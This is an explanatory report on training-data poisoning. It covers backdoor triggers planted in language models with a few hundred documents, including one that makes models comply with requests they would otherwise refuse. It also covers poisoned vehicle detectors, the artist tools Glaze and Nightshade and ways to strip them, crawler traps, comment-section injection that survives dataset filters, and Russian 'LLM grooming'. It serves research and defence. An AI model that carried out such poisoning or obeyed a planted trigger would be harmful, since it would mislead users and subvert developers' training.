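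The clearest figures come from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions with answers, some of which contained the trigger and a German answer. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That is 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. The team fitted a formula to these results:

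attack success rate ≈ (2 / n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned samples. According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number of poisoned samples the attacker needs by only about five. The totals it gives are too low, perhaps because the coefficients are rounded, and the researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

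The number of planted samples an attacker needs is constant only while everything else stays the same. In the dataset of 1,000, the attacker needed from 20 to 90 samples for 80 per cent success, depending on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. An outsider would not know the learning rate or most of the other settings.

### How far the constant number extends

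Gibberish and unexpected German are nearly harmless outputs. Souly and colleagues chose them because they could measure both during training, whereas a tendency to obey dangerous requests becomes visible only after a developer has taught the model to refuse such requests. They tested that more serious behaviour in fine-tuning, where a trigger made models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The number of planted samples again mattered far more than their share of the data. However, the attacker in that test supplied part of the fine-tuning data, which developers often commission from contractors instead of scraping from the web.

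The experiments also did not show that a backdoor from scraped text survives the rest of a developer's training. Training on about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Those examples targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real developer would seldom know.

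A later study suggests that harder behaviours need far more samples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get models that operate a computer to run an attacker's command. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave them a full course of further training on clean data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size. When they poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text, or roughly half a million documents for the largest model, the best version of the attack worked in about half of attempts. The study changed both the behaviour and the later training, so its results don't show which raised the number of samples needed. In either case, the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour and is not a general threshold.

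An attacker who only wants to make a model worse faces a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of small language models and measured the damage on clean text. It followed approximately a power law:

relative rise in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × (poisoning rate)^a

Both C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The paper also proves that if the model responded smoothly to poisoning, a would normally be 2, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents are not whole numbers, which the paper attributes to rare but informative examples in the data. Whatever the exponent, the damage depends on the rate, so a fixed number of bad samples does less harm as the dataset grows.

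### TNO's attack on a vehicle detector

The experiment by Liezenga and colleagues at TNO is the closest of the three to military use. They collected 1,456 pictures from public sources, with 2,438 vehicles marked in them. Most of the pictures were taken from the ground and show the vehicles large in the frame. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, two detectors that others had already trained on everyday objects, for 30 passes each through the pictures.

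The attack, with its pasted square and false "military truck" labels, came from earlier civilian research. The colourful, slightly transparent square sat in the top-left corner of the picture. The team tried nine sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, and the ranges below cover all nine. The clean score, from 0 to 100, combines how many vehicles the detector classified correctly with how few it got wrong.

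| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

In the original civilian work, a 30 per cent poisoning rate gave success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two standard datasets with YOLOv3. On military vehicles, the highest success rate with YOLOv3 was 28.9 per cent. With YOLOv10, a 30 per cent poisoning rate gave a success rate of 39.4 per cent with the smallest patch, but no more than 24 per cent with any of the other eight sizes. Success showed no consistent relation to patch size, so the 39.4 per cent result may well be due to chance.

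The clean scores fell by at least eight points in every run with a rate of 30 per cent or more, as one would expect if much of the poisoning's effect came from the false labels. If a third of the cars and tanks in the training data are labelled "military truck", a detector will start to classify cars and tanks as trucks, with or without a square in the corner.

### TNO's patch detector

Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool, AutoDetect, that searches a dataset for pasted patches before training. It uses an autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels over each picture, averages the rebuilding error inside it, and takes the highest average as the picture's suspicion score. It then compares this score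 with the errors on a small set of clean pictures. For the military data, this set had only 99 pictures, few enough for a person to check by hand.

The team reports the results as AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AutoDetect reached 0.941 on the military pictures, and the best older method the team tried on them reached 0.902.

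These figures are for patches 25 pixels wide, the same size as the window. On a large civilian dataset, the score dropped to 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel ones, which is no better than guessing. The researchers doubt that patches so small would affect a model enough to matter. Yet in their own attack, the best results at a 30 per cent rate came from a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3 and a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10. A smaller window raised the score for 15-pixel patches to 0.831, but even the best setting gave only 0.632 for 10-pixel ones.

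Half the pictures in these tests were poisoned, and AUROC does not reflect how rare poisoned pictures are in practice. In a collection of a million pictures with 440 poisoned ones, a detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean pictures would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check them all.

### Why the percentages differ so much

| Experiment | Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Result |
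|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text model | 1,000 per target | 0.00025% | 6 of 10 pictures mislabelled, at least 9 of 10 wrongly filtered |
| Language models from scratch | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% | Gibberish after the trigger at every size |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Over 80% success |
| Vehicle detectors, fine-tuned | About 440 at most | 30% | 17–39% success |

TNO's whole collection, including test images, had 1,456 images, so a 30 per cent rate meant at most about 440 poisoned images. That rate was over 100,000 times the rate in the image-text experiment, mostly because TNO's dataset was much smaller. The number of poisoned samples was less than half as large.

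TNO's results can't show whether 440 marked pictures would also be enough in a set of a million. The team never varied the amount of clean data, so the number of marked pictures and their share of the set always rose together. In a larger set, correctly labelled cars and tanks would vastly outnumber the mislabelled ones, so the part of the effect that came from false labels would probably fade. A link between the patch and the label might persist, as the link between trigger and gibberish did in the language models, but the experiment can't show how strong that link was.

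The tasks also differ. The image-text model only had to misclassify one familiar picture, and the language models had to produce nonsense after a fixed phrase. A vehicle detector has to find every object in a scene, draw a box around each and label it, and the attack had to make it mislabel vehicles that were not in its training data. One would expect the attack on the detector to take more samples.

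Prior training may also have made TNO's detectors harder to mislead. They had already learned a good deal about cars and trucks, whereas the image-text model and most of the language models learned everything from the poisoned dataset. But prior training is unlikely to explain the weak attack on its own, because the GPT-3.5-turbo results show that fine-tuning can also be very easy to poison.

All three attackers had some control over what the model was supposed to learn from each sample. TNO's attacker rewrote labels, and the attacker who poisoned documents wrote both the trigger and the response. Carlini and colleagues' attacker couldn't edit captions, but could choose suitable ones from a list of 408 million and pair them with contradictory pictures. None of these attacks is clean-label poisoning, and the depot's owner has no list of captions to choose from.

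The counts also include only samples that reached training. The teams put theirs directly into the dataset and did no curation afterwards, so an outsider would have to plant more. On Wikipedia, at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed edits would reach a snapshot. Getting 250 altered articles into one could therefore take nearly 4,000 edits, and the developer's filters might still remove many of those articles. The counts for Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their own pictures, also include only the samples that a model trains on.

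### Objects in front of a real sensor

None of the three experiments staged a physical object for a camera, an aircraft or a satellite. TNO's square had the same pattern and position in every picture of a given run, whereas a painted panel on a truck would appear at different angles and sizes, in sun and shade, and sometimes under mud. *DETOUR (2026)*, a paper on backdoors in object detectors, describes how changes in distance, viewing angle and position make a trigger harder for a detector to learn.

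*CIS-BA* (2025) describes two studies in which civilian researchers poisoned object detectors with many photographs of a real T-shirt, using clean labels in the second. The researchers added more photographs taken in conditions where the trigger worked poorly. An army could make this adjustment only by training its own detector and hoping that the enemy's behaved similarly. *FIGhost* (2025) describes other teams' use of stickers and traffic cones, and warns that attacks designed on a computer are hard to carry over to the physical world. These tests suggest that a physical trigger can work for an ordinary camera at fairly close range, but from orbit the same T-shirt would cover only a pixel or two.

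Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a physical patch would mislead a detector as their pasted one did, or whether AutoDetect would find it. They call for military datasets with real patches in the scene and suggest that researchers begin with an existing civilian dataset. An earlier US Marine Corps thesis, Strom's *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), compared poisoning with evasion on computer-generated clusters of points, which are even further from real sensor data than images with pasted patches.

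## Artists' poisoning tools and the tests of whether they can be removed

Artists are the civilians whose position is most like the depot owner's. Most of them find customers by showing their work online, where anyone can copy it. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but nothing forces developers to comply. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists. More than 95 per cent of the artists posted work online. Of those, 53 per cent had cut back because of AI imitation or expected to, and many thought this would hurt their careers.

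Artists who can't stop their pictures from being copied can still alter them. Website owners have tried crawler traps and planted text, as in the Poison Fountain project, but artists mostly use Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago. Both make small changes to a picture's pixels that people barely notice but that mislead a model. The caption can stay true, so this is clean-label poisoning. Whether such fine changes would survive on a real object in front of a distant sensor is a separate question, because artists edit the image file itself.

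### How Glaze disguises a style

Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune an existing image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, on perhaps 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. An encoder first turns each picture's pixels into a list of numbers, called its features, and the generator learns which features go with which words. Two pictures that look alike to a person can have quite different features.

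Glaze begins by choosing a target style, such as Van Gogh's, at random from styles that are fairly far from the artist's own. An existing model then repaints the artwork in that style while keeping the subject and composition. Finally, Glaze searches for a small change to the original that brings its features close to those of the repainted version:

choose the change d that minimises the distance between features(artwork + d) and features(repainted artwork), while the visible difference stays below a limit p

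The repainted version serves only as a guide, and the artist never publishes it. Because it shows the same scene as the original, the search uses most of the permitted change to alter style rather than content.

The team measured visible difference with LPIPS, a score meant to match how different two images look to people. At a limit of 0.05, more than 92 per cent of 1,156 artists were willing to post the altered pictures. At 0.2 the changes are obvious, but about a third were willing to post them.

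The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on altered pictures and asked artists to judge the imitations. Over 93 per cent of the ratings called the protection successful, compared with under 5 per cent for unaltered pictures. The figure was still 87.2 per cent when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were altered, and at least 85 per cent when the imitator first tried to remove the alterations with noise or compression. A rating of "successful" could mean that the imitation had the wrong style or only that it was ugly, which is a reasonable standard for an artist worried about losing sales.

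### How Nightshade redirects a word

Glaze spoils one person's fine-tuned copy of a model, while Nightshade is meant to damage the base model and so affect everyone who uses it. In *Nightshade* (2023), presented at a security conference in 2024, Shan, Ding and colleagues tried to make models draw the wrong thing in response to an ordinary word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog.

They thought a few pictures might be enough because even a huge dataset contains few examples of most things. LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million pictures, but only about 0.1 per cent of them are paired with the word "dog", and over 92 per cent of nouns are each paired with less than 0.04 per cent of them.

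To attack "dog", Nightshade starts with real dog photographs whose captions are plainly about dogs. An image generator then produces pictures of very typical cats. For each dog photograph, Nightshade searches for a small change that brings the photograph's features close to those of one of the cat pictures. The calculation is the same as in Glaze, with a cat picture in place of the repainted artwork and a limit of 0.07 on the change. The altered photograph still looks like a dog. The altered photographs all push a model in the same direction, while ordinary dog photographs vary so much that their effects partly cancel out. Each picture took about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

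The team tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with 100,000 pictures each. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). An attack succeeded if an automatic classifier did not recognise the requested concept in the generated picture. With clean models, this happened less than 8 per cent of the time. Attacks using ordinary mislabelled pictures needed 500 to 1,000 samples to work well. With Nightshade, 50 samples gave a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, and 200 gave more than 84 per cent. The attack also worked when the team computed the changes with one model and trained a different one on the altered pictures, with success rates of at least 72 per cent for 200 samples.

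The damage spread to related words, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy". The table gives the attack's success rates on SDXL for concepts at increasing distances from the poisoned one, measured in the model's representation of words.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range (average) | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
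| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The poisoned model drew distant concepts no worse than a clean model did. Poisoning 250 concepts at once, however, made SDXL bad at drawing almost everything. This took 25,000 altered pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a far higher poisoning rate than anyone could expect to reach in a web-scale dataset.

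The small sample counts also depend on small training sets. Dogs are common in ordinary data, unlike the trigger phrase in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and every clean picture of a dog weakens Nightshade's effect. In the model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, at about 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to the concept. The average concept had 2,260 such pictures, whereas the three existing models had originally learned each concept from about 986,000. If the same proportion holds at that scale, redirecting one word in a large model trained from scratch would take nearly 20,000 altered pictures, though a hundred may be enough during a modest update to a finished model.

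Training a poisoned model on more clean data removed little of the damage. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on 500 altered pictures still failed 84 per cent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

Shan and colleagues also tried several ways to filter out Nightshade's pictures. A standard check for captions that don't match their pictures found 89 per cent of the crudely mislabelled samples but only 47 per cent of Nightshade's, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean pictures. Replacing all the captions with machine-written ones barely helped, because the captioning software also described the poisoned picture as a dog. These defences were general-purpose, and the researchers suggested that a filter built specifically for their method might do better, but left that to others.

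### Can an imitator get round Glaze?

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Before fine-tuning, they tried four ways of weakening the protection, most of which required only software anyone can download. The most effective was to add random noise to each picture and then clean up the picture with an image-enlarging model.

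To measure the results, they showed paid raters pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five raters judged each pair, for ten subjects per artist. If the protection had no effect, raters would prefer each kind half the time:

success rate = share of ratings that prefer the imitation made from protected art (50% means that the protection made no difference)

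The best single method had a median success rate of over 40 per cent against all three tools, with similar results for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) and historical ones (42.2 per cent). So the protection still had a slight effect, but artists could not rely on it. When the researchers took the best of the four methods for each picture, the result beat the imitation made from unprotected art. That comparison favours the imitator, because it allows four attempts with protected art and only one with unprotected art.

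Glaze had also performed worse than expected before anyone tried to remove it. Raters preferred the imitation from Glazed pictures 30 per cent of the time. Judging by Glaze's original evaluation, the figure should have been at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to small differences between their standard fine-tuning program and the one Glaze's developers had used. An artist can't control the settings an imitator uses and usually can't find out what they are.

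The raters were not artists; most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that might discredit the tools. Ordinary buyers' opinions still matter if the harm is lost sales. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the studies asked different people different questions. Protection also varied a great deal between artists, who could not check how vulnerable they were. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected? Predicting and Tailoring Protection against Style Mimicry by Personalization* (November 2026) takes up this problem.

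Glaze's developers reproduced the noise-based attack and confirmed that it seriously weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They objected that the attack also destroys part of the artwork, especially in faces and textured pictures, although they later acknowledged that the attackers' own code produced better images than their reconstruction. They quickly released version 2.1, which resists the attack better but came too late for the study.

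The two teams disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists will publish work they would otherwise have held back. Glaze's developers answer that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect, that imitation is harming artists now, and that artists will update their tools and treat their pictures again. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, made a similar comparison with firewalls in Cheddar's *Artists get creative to protect their work from generative AI*. The comparison holds for new pictures, but an updated Glaze does nothing for a picture that an imitator has already downloaded, whereas an updated firewall protects everything behind it from then on.

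### LightShed and general-purpose editing

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented the specialised filter that Nightshade's developers had left to others. Because anyone can download the artists' tools, they could run the tools on clean pictures to make as many examples of the changes as they wanted. They then trained a model to recognise those changes. It found 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade pictures in their tests and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It also works against Glaze and several other tools.

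LightShed tries to reconstruct the hidden change from the altered picture alone. If it finds one, it flags the picture and subtracts the change. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) explain in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* that this works because the poisoning tools' changes are much more regular than the pictures, with patterns that recur from one image to the next. Applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other, which an artist might do for extra safety, made the changes easier to detect.

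LightShed's score on Nightshade is far better than anything AutoDetect achieved on pasted patches, but its task was easier in one important way, because it had been trained with the same tool it had to detect. It raised no false alarms in the test, but it could still raise some among billions of pictures. False alarms matter less for a scraper than for an army with a small collection, since a scraper can throw away a few good pictures and lose almost nothing. Most developers would have to build their own version, because LightShed's code is available only on request and for research.

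Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that LightShed did poorly against Mist. People who compared generated cat pictures preferred, in over 85 per cent of cases, those made from unprotected images to those made from images that LightShed had cleaned.

The same study found that a specialised tool may be unnecessary. The researchers asked ordinary image-editing models, including a commercial one from OpenAI, to remove the noise, without telling them anything about the protection. Raters preferred the results from OpenAI's model to LightShed's in at least 87 per cent of pairs, though this user study had only 21 participants and covered neither Glaze nor Nightshade. The approach worked to some degree against all six of the protection and watermarking schemes they tried. The researchers also tried to strengthen one of these,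 a tool that protects photographs of faces, by running their editing model while computing the protective noise, but only 17 per cent of the pictures then resisted removal.

An editing model partly redraws any image it cleans. This hardly matters to someone copying an artist's style, but an analyst counting vehicles could not trust an image in which software had generated some of the detail.

A developer can also make the model less sensitive to poisoned pictures without altering the pictures themselves. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes a more robust image encoder and tests it against Nightshade, Glaze and Mist.

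### The advantage of moving second

Before Glaze existed, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues explained why such tools would struggle in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They studied Fawkes and LowKey, two programs that alter people's photographs to mislead face recognition. Users alter a photograph once, before posting it, and it then has to fool every model trained on it. A developer can wait for a later model, which may ignore the changes without anyone intending it. A developer can also run the public tool on other photographs and use the results to train a model that resists or detects the changes.

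Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, knew this argument and tested the second response. Artists still rated the protection successful more than 88 per cent of the time. Shan and colleagues reasoned that a weakened disguise often fails completely against a face recogniser, which has to assign a name, whereas even a small leftover distortion shows in a generated picture. Hönig and colleagues' results suggest that this was too optimistic for the first version of Glaze. Even if the reasoning were right, it would not help the depot's owner, because a vehicle detector also has to assign a label.

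A collector who keeps copies of protected pictures can wait for a way to remove the protection. If an artist later replaces a picture with a better-protected version, that doesn't remove any copies of the old one in web archives or private datasets. Shan and colleagues themselves warned that a future countermeasure could expose pictures that Glaze had already protected.

Developers need access to a poisoning tool to study it at length, and artists can't avoid giving them that access when hundreds of thousands of strangers can download the tool. An army could keep its method secret, which would deny the enemy a supply of matched examples like the one LightShed learned from.

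Moving second also helps only a collector who checks the data before training or can afford to train again. An imitator can retrain in 20 minutes, but training the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000. Shan and colleagues argue that the owner of a poisoned base model can do little except return to an earlier version.

Detection may still serve an artist's purpose. If a developer's filter finds Nightshade's changes and discards the picture, the developer no longer trains on it, which is what the artist wanted. LightShed undermines this protection by cleaning pictures so that developers can use them. An army gains much less than an artist when a filter discards its images, because it wants the enemy's model to make a particular mistake.

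### Downloads and real-world damage

Artists took up both tools quickly. They downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, and Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million downloads for the two combined.

Nobody appears to have shown that these downloads have damaged a commercial base model. Nightshade's results all come from models that its developers poisoned themselves. The closest thing to a commercial test was a trial of Glaze on scenario.gg, a paid service that learns a style from pictures its customers upload. Shan and colleagues uploaded Glazed work by 23 artists, and raters judged the protection successful about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 7 per cent for unaltered work. Glaze could therefore disrupt a system whose workings Shan and colleagues did not know, but they supplied all the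 training pictures and nobody tried to clean them.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many altered pictures have ended up in training sets, because some people never use a program they have downloaded and crawlers miss many pictures. Nightshade is also strongest when the altered pictures all push a word towards the same wrong meaning, so artists who each chose a different target would partly cancel one another out. If a commercial model started drawing dogs badly, outsiders would struggle to trace the cause without access to the training data.

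## Planted content found in real crawls, datasets and chatbots

Outsiders can sometimes check whether planted text reached a training set, which they cannot do for altered pictures. Common Crawl publishes the web pages it archives and an index of them. Each monthly release contains roughly two billion items, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's disinformation researchers. Some developers also release the finished datasets they build from Common Crawl. Several teams have searched these collections for planted text or run archived pages through developers' filters to see which pass.

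### Injection and survival

Wikipedia supplies only a small part of the text that language models train on. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own. They distinguish injection, which means getting text onto a page, from survival, which means that the text is still there after a crawler has copied the page, software has extracted the readable text and the developer has filtered the result. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities, each calculated only for pages that passed the step before:

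P(planted text reaches the dataset) = P(an outsider can write on the page) × P(the extracted text includes the comment) × P(the page passes the filters)

The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release for comment sections. In their own copies of pages that had them, they replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on real websites. They then processed the altered copies with the tools used for Dolma 3, a dataset whose makers publish their methods.

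| Step | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extracted text includes the planted comment | 71.9% | about 2,440 |
| Rules on length, repetition, blocked sites and so on | 28.8% | about 700 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | about 280 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | about 130 |

The result is 0.13 per cent. The filters mostly removed pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Even with their original comments, only 7.2 per cent of pages passed, compared with 5.5 per cent of the altered ones. The filters score whole documents, so a short comment passes or fails with the page around it.

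The first figure in the table overstates what an attacker could do, because a page with comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate count by the same team, only 23 per cent of pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the overall estimate to about 0.03 per cent. Some of them presumably also have moderators or spam filters that a scan of the page can't detect.

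Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. But an attacker would reach 0.13 per cent only by commenting on every page with a comment section, which is nearly 70 million pages in a crawl of two billion. Souly and colleagues' language models learned a backdoor from 250 documents. By the same estimate, getting 250 comments into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts on random pages, or about 6,300 posted comments if the attacker skipped pages without a comment section.

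However, the figure of 250 documents may not apply to comments. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. Their backdoor also produced gibberish, which is easily lost before training. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7 per cent, and a plain claim that one company is better than another in 65.3 per cent.

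The training experiment therefore used plain claims. The team wrote short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50 per cent. The scores below are for the largest model, before and after further training as a chat assistant.

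| Planted share of tokens | Before chat training | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the lowest rate changed the model's preferences noticeably, but clean chat training removed most of the effect. The remaining two or three points may be chance, because the test had only 20 items per pair of companies. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. If that trend continues, a commercial model many times larger would keep very little of a bias planted this way.

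The small percentages also make the amount of planted text look smaller than it was. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 per cent is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the measured survival rate, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for 10,000 to survive.

The team used the same method to rule out advertising as another route for planting text. Advertisers can pay to place their words on thousands of pages, but the team found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data. Browsers load most advertisements by running a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. The collector's copy can therefore lack content that every human visitor sees.

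### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Some website owners already plant text for crawlers. Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, adds a maze of linked pages to a site and fills them with meaningless generated prose. Its purpose is to waste crawlers' time, and any effect on training is a side benefit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar trap called Iocaine on their own computers in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Their crawler finished an ordinary site with comparable pages after 395 requests. It still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in the trap when they stopped it after 1,500 requests.

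Poison Fountain, a web service dating from December 2025, targets AI training itself. It generates readable text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can forward crawlers to it. The developer promotes it in a dedicated Reddit community and wrote over half of the posts there. About 40 per cent of the community's threads contain a claim that the service works, and 16 per cent contain doubts. Elsewhere on Reddit, campaigners rarely discuss poisoning text and code. In 25 communities with 931,640 posts about AI, researchers found 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against it, and only 151 of those concerned data poisoning other than altered images.

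Zhang and colleagues compared the claims with what crawlers had stored. They collected eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such content, looked for them in Common Crawl's six releases from January to June 2026, and read every archived page.

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
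| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |

The tools' developers ran all three sites that appear in the archive. One of the five missing addresses belonged to an independent user of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

These counts are minimums. The team found another 4,353 documents on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, but the table leaves them out because no Reddit post had disclosed the sites. Poison Fountain is especially hard to count because it generates new text for every request, so nobody can search an archive for known passages. Website owners can also forward crawlers to it without telling anyone.

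Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training set. FineWeb is a large public dataset filtered from Common Crawl's releases up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. Those releases contain 53 pages from the Nepenthes maze. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb's data from two releases, which together had captured 36 of the 53. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one Nepenthes page, whose timestamp matches the capture to the second. The text was nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter rated it English with 98.5 per cent confidence.

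The team also rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran the more recent maze pages through them. About 3 per cent passed. At that rate, one page in 36 would be expected to survive, which matches the one that did. A single page can't establish a survival rate, but the match suggests that the rebuilt filters behave much like the real ones. The team did the same with the filters for C4 and DCLM, two other public text datasets.

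| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

A page's format can determine whether it passes a filter, so a low rate in this table doesn't mean that the filter recognised sabotage. FineWeb's filters removed a larger share of genuine documentation than of Poison Fountain's false imitations of it. The blogger's trap passed these filters 69.1 per cent of the time because its pages were laid out more like ordinary articles. When the team changed only the format of similar pages, the survival rate ranged from 0 to 92 per cent.

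Defective code got past filters much more easily than nonsense prose. Three members of the team read a sample of Poison Fountain's output and found that 66.5 per cent of the code documents had real faults, such as broken logic or a misused programming function. The team then ran all the code it had collected through the published filters for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. Of this code, 93.6 per cent passed, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing programs. Among the audited documents that passed, 65.2 per cent were defective, so the filters had hardly reduced the share. The filters check whether code has the right form, and nearly all of Poison Fountain's code does.

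This result comes from rebuilt filters, and nobody has reported finding the code in a released dataset. StarCoder2's developers collected files from code repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to put the code into a repository. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on this material, but they did run three sets of poisoned data from earlier research through the filters, including one that makes a model obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. The poisoned sets' survival rates differed from those of the clean originals by no more than 6.4 percentage points, so poison with a demonstrated effect passes the filters about as often as harmless text.

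### The Pravda network

Governments can plant far more text than a few protesting programmers can. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites produce nothing original and copy from Russian state media and sympathetic commentators. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) counted roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles, but other counts exceed 190 sites. Because few people read the sites, the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the network's real target was AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

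Leaked papers from a different Russian operation do show such an intention. They come from the Social Design Agency, a contractor under Western sanctions, and describe plans for imitation encyclopedias and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to influence chatbots. Bloomberg obtained the papers, and InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises them. The agency built at least three of the encyclopedias, for Armenia, before the hosting company shut them down. These plans are not evidence that any model was affected.

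In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported the first widely cited evidence of an effect on chatbots. It questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder, about a third of the answers repeated the falsehood, nearly half identified it as disinformation, and the rest were inconclusive.

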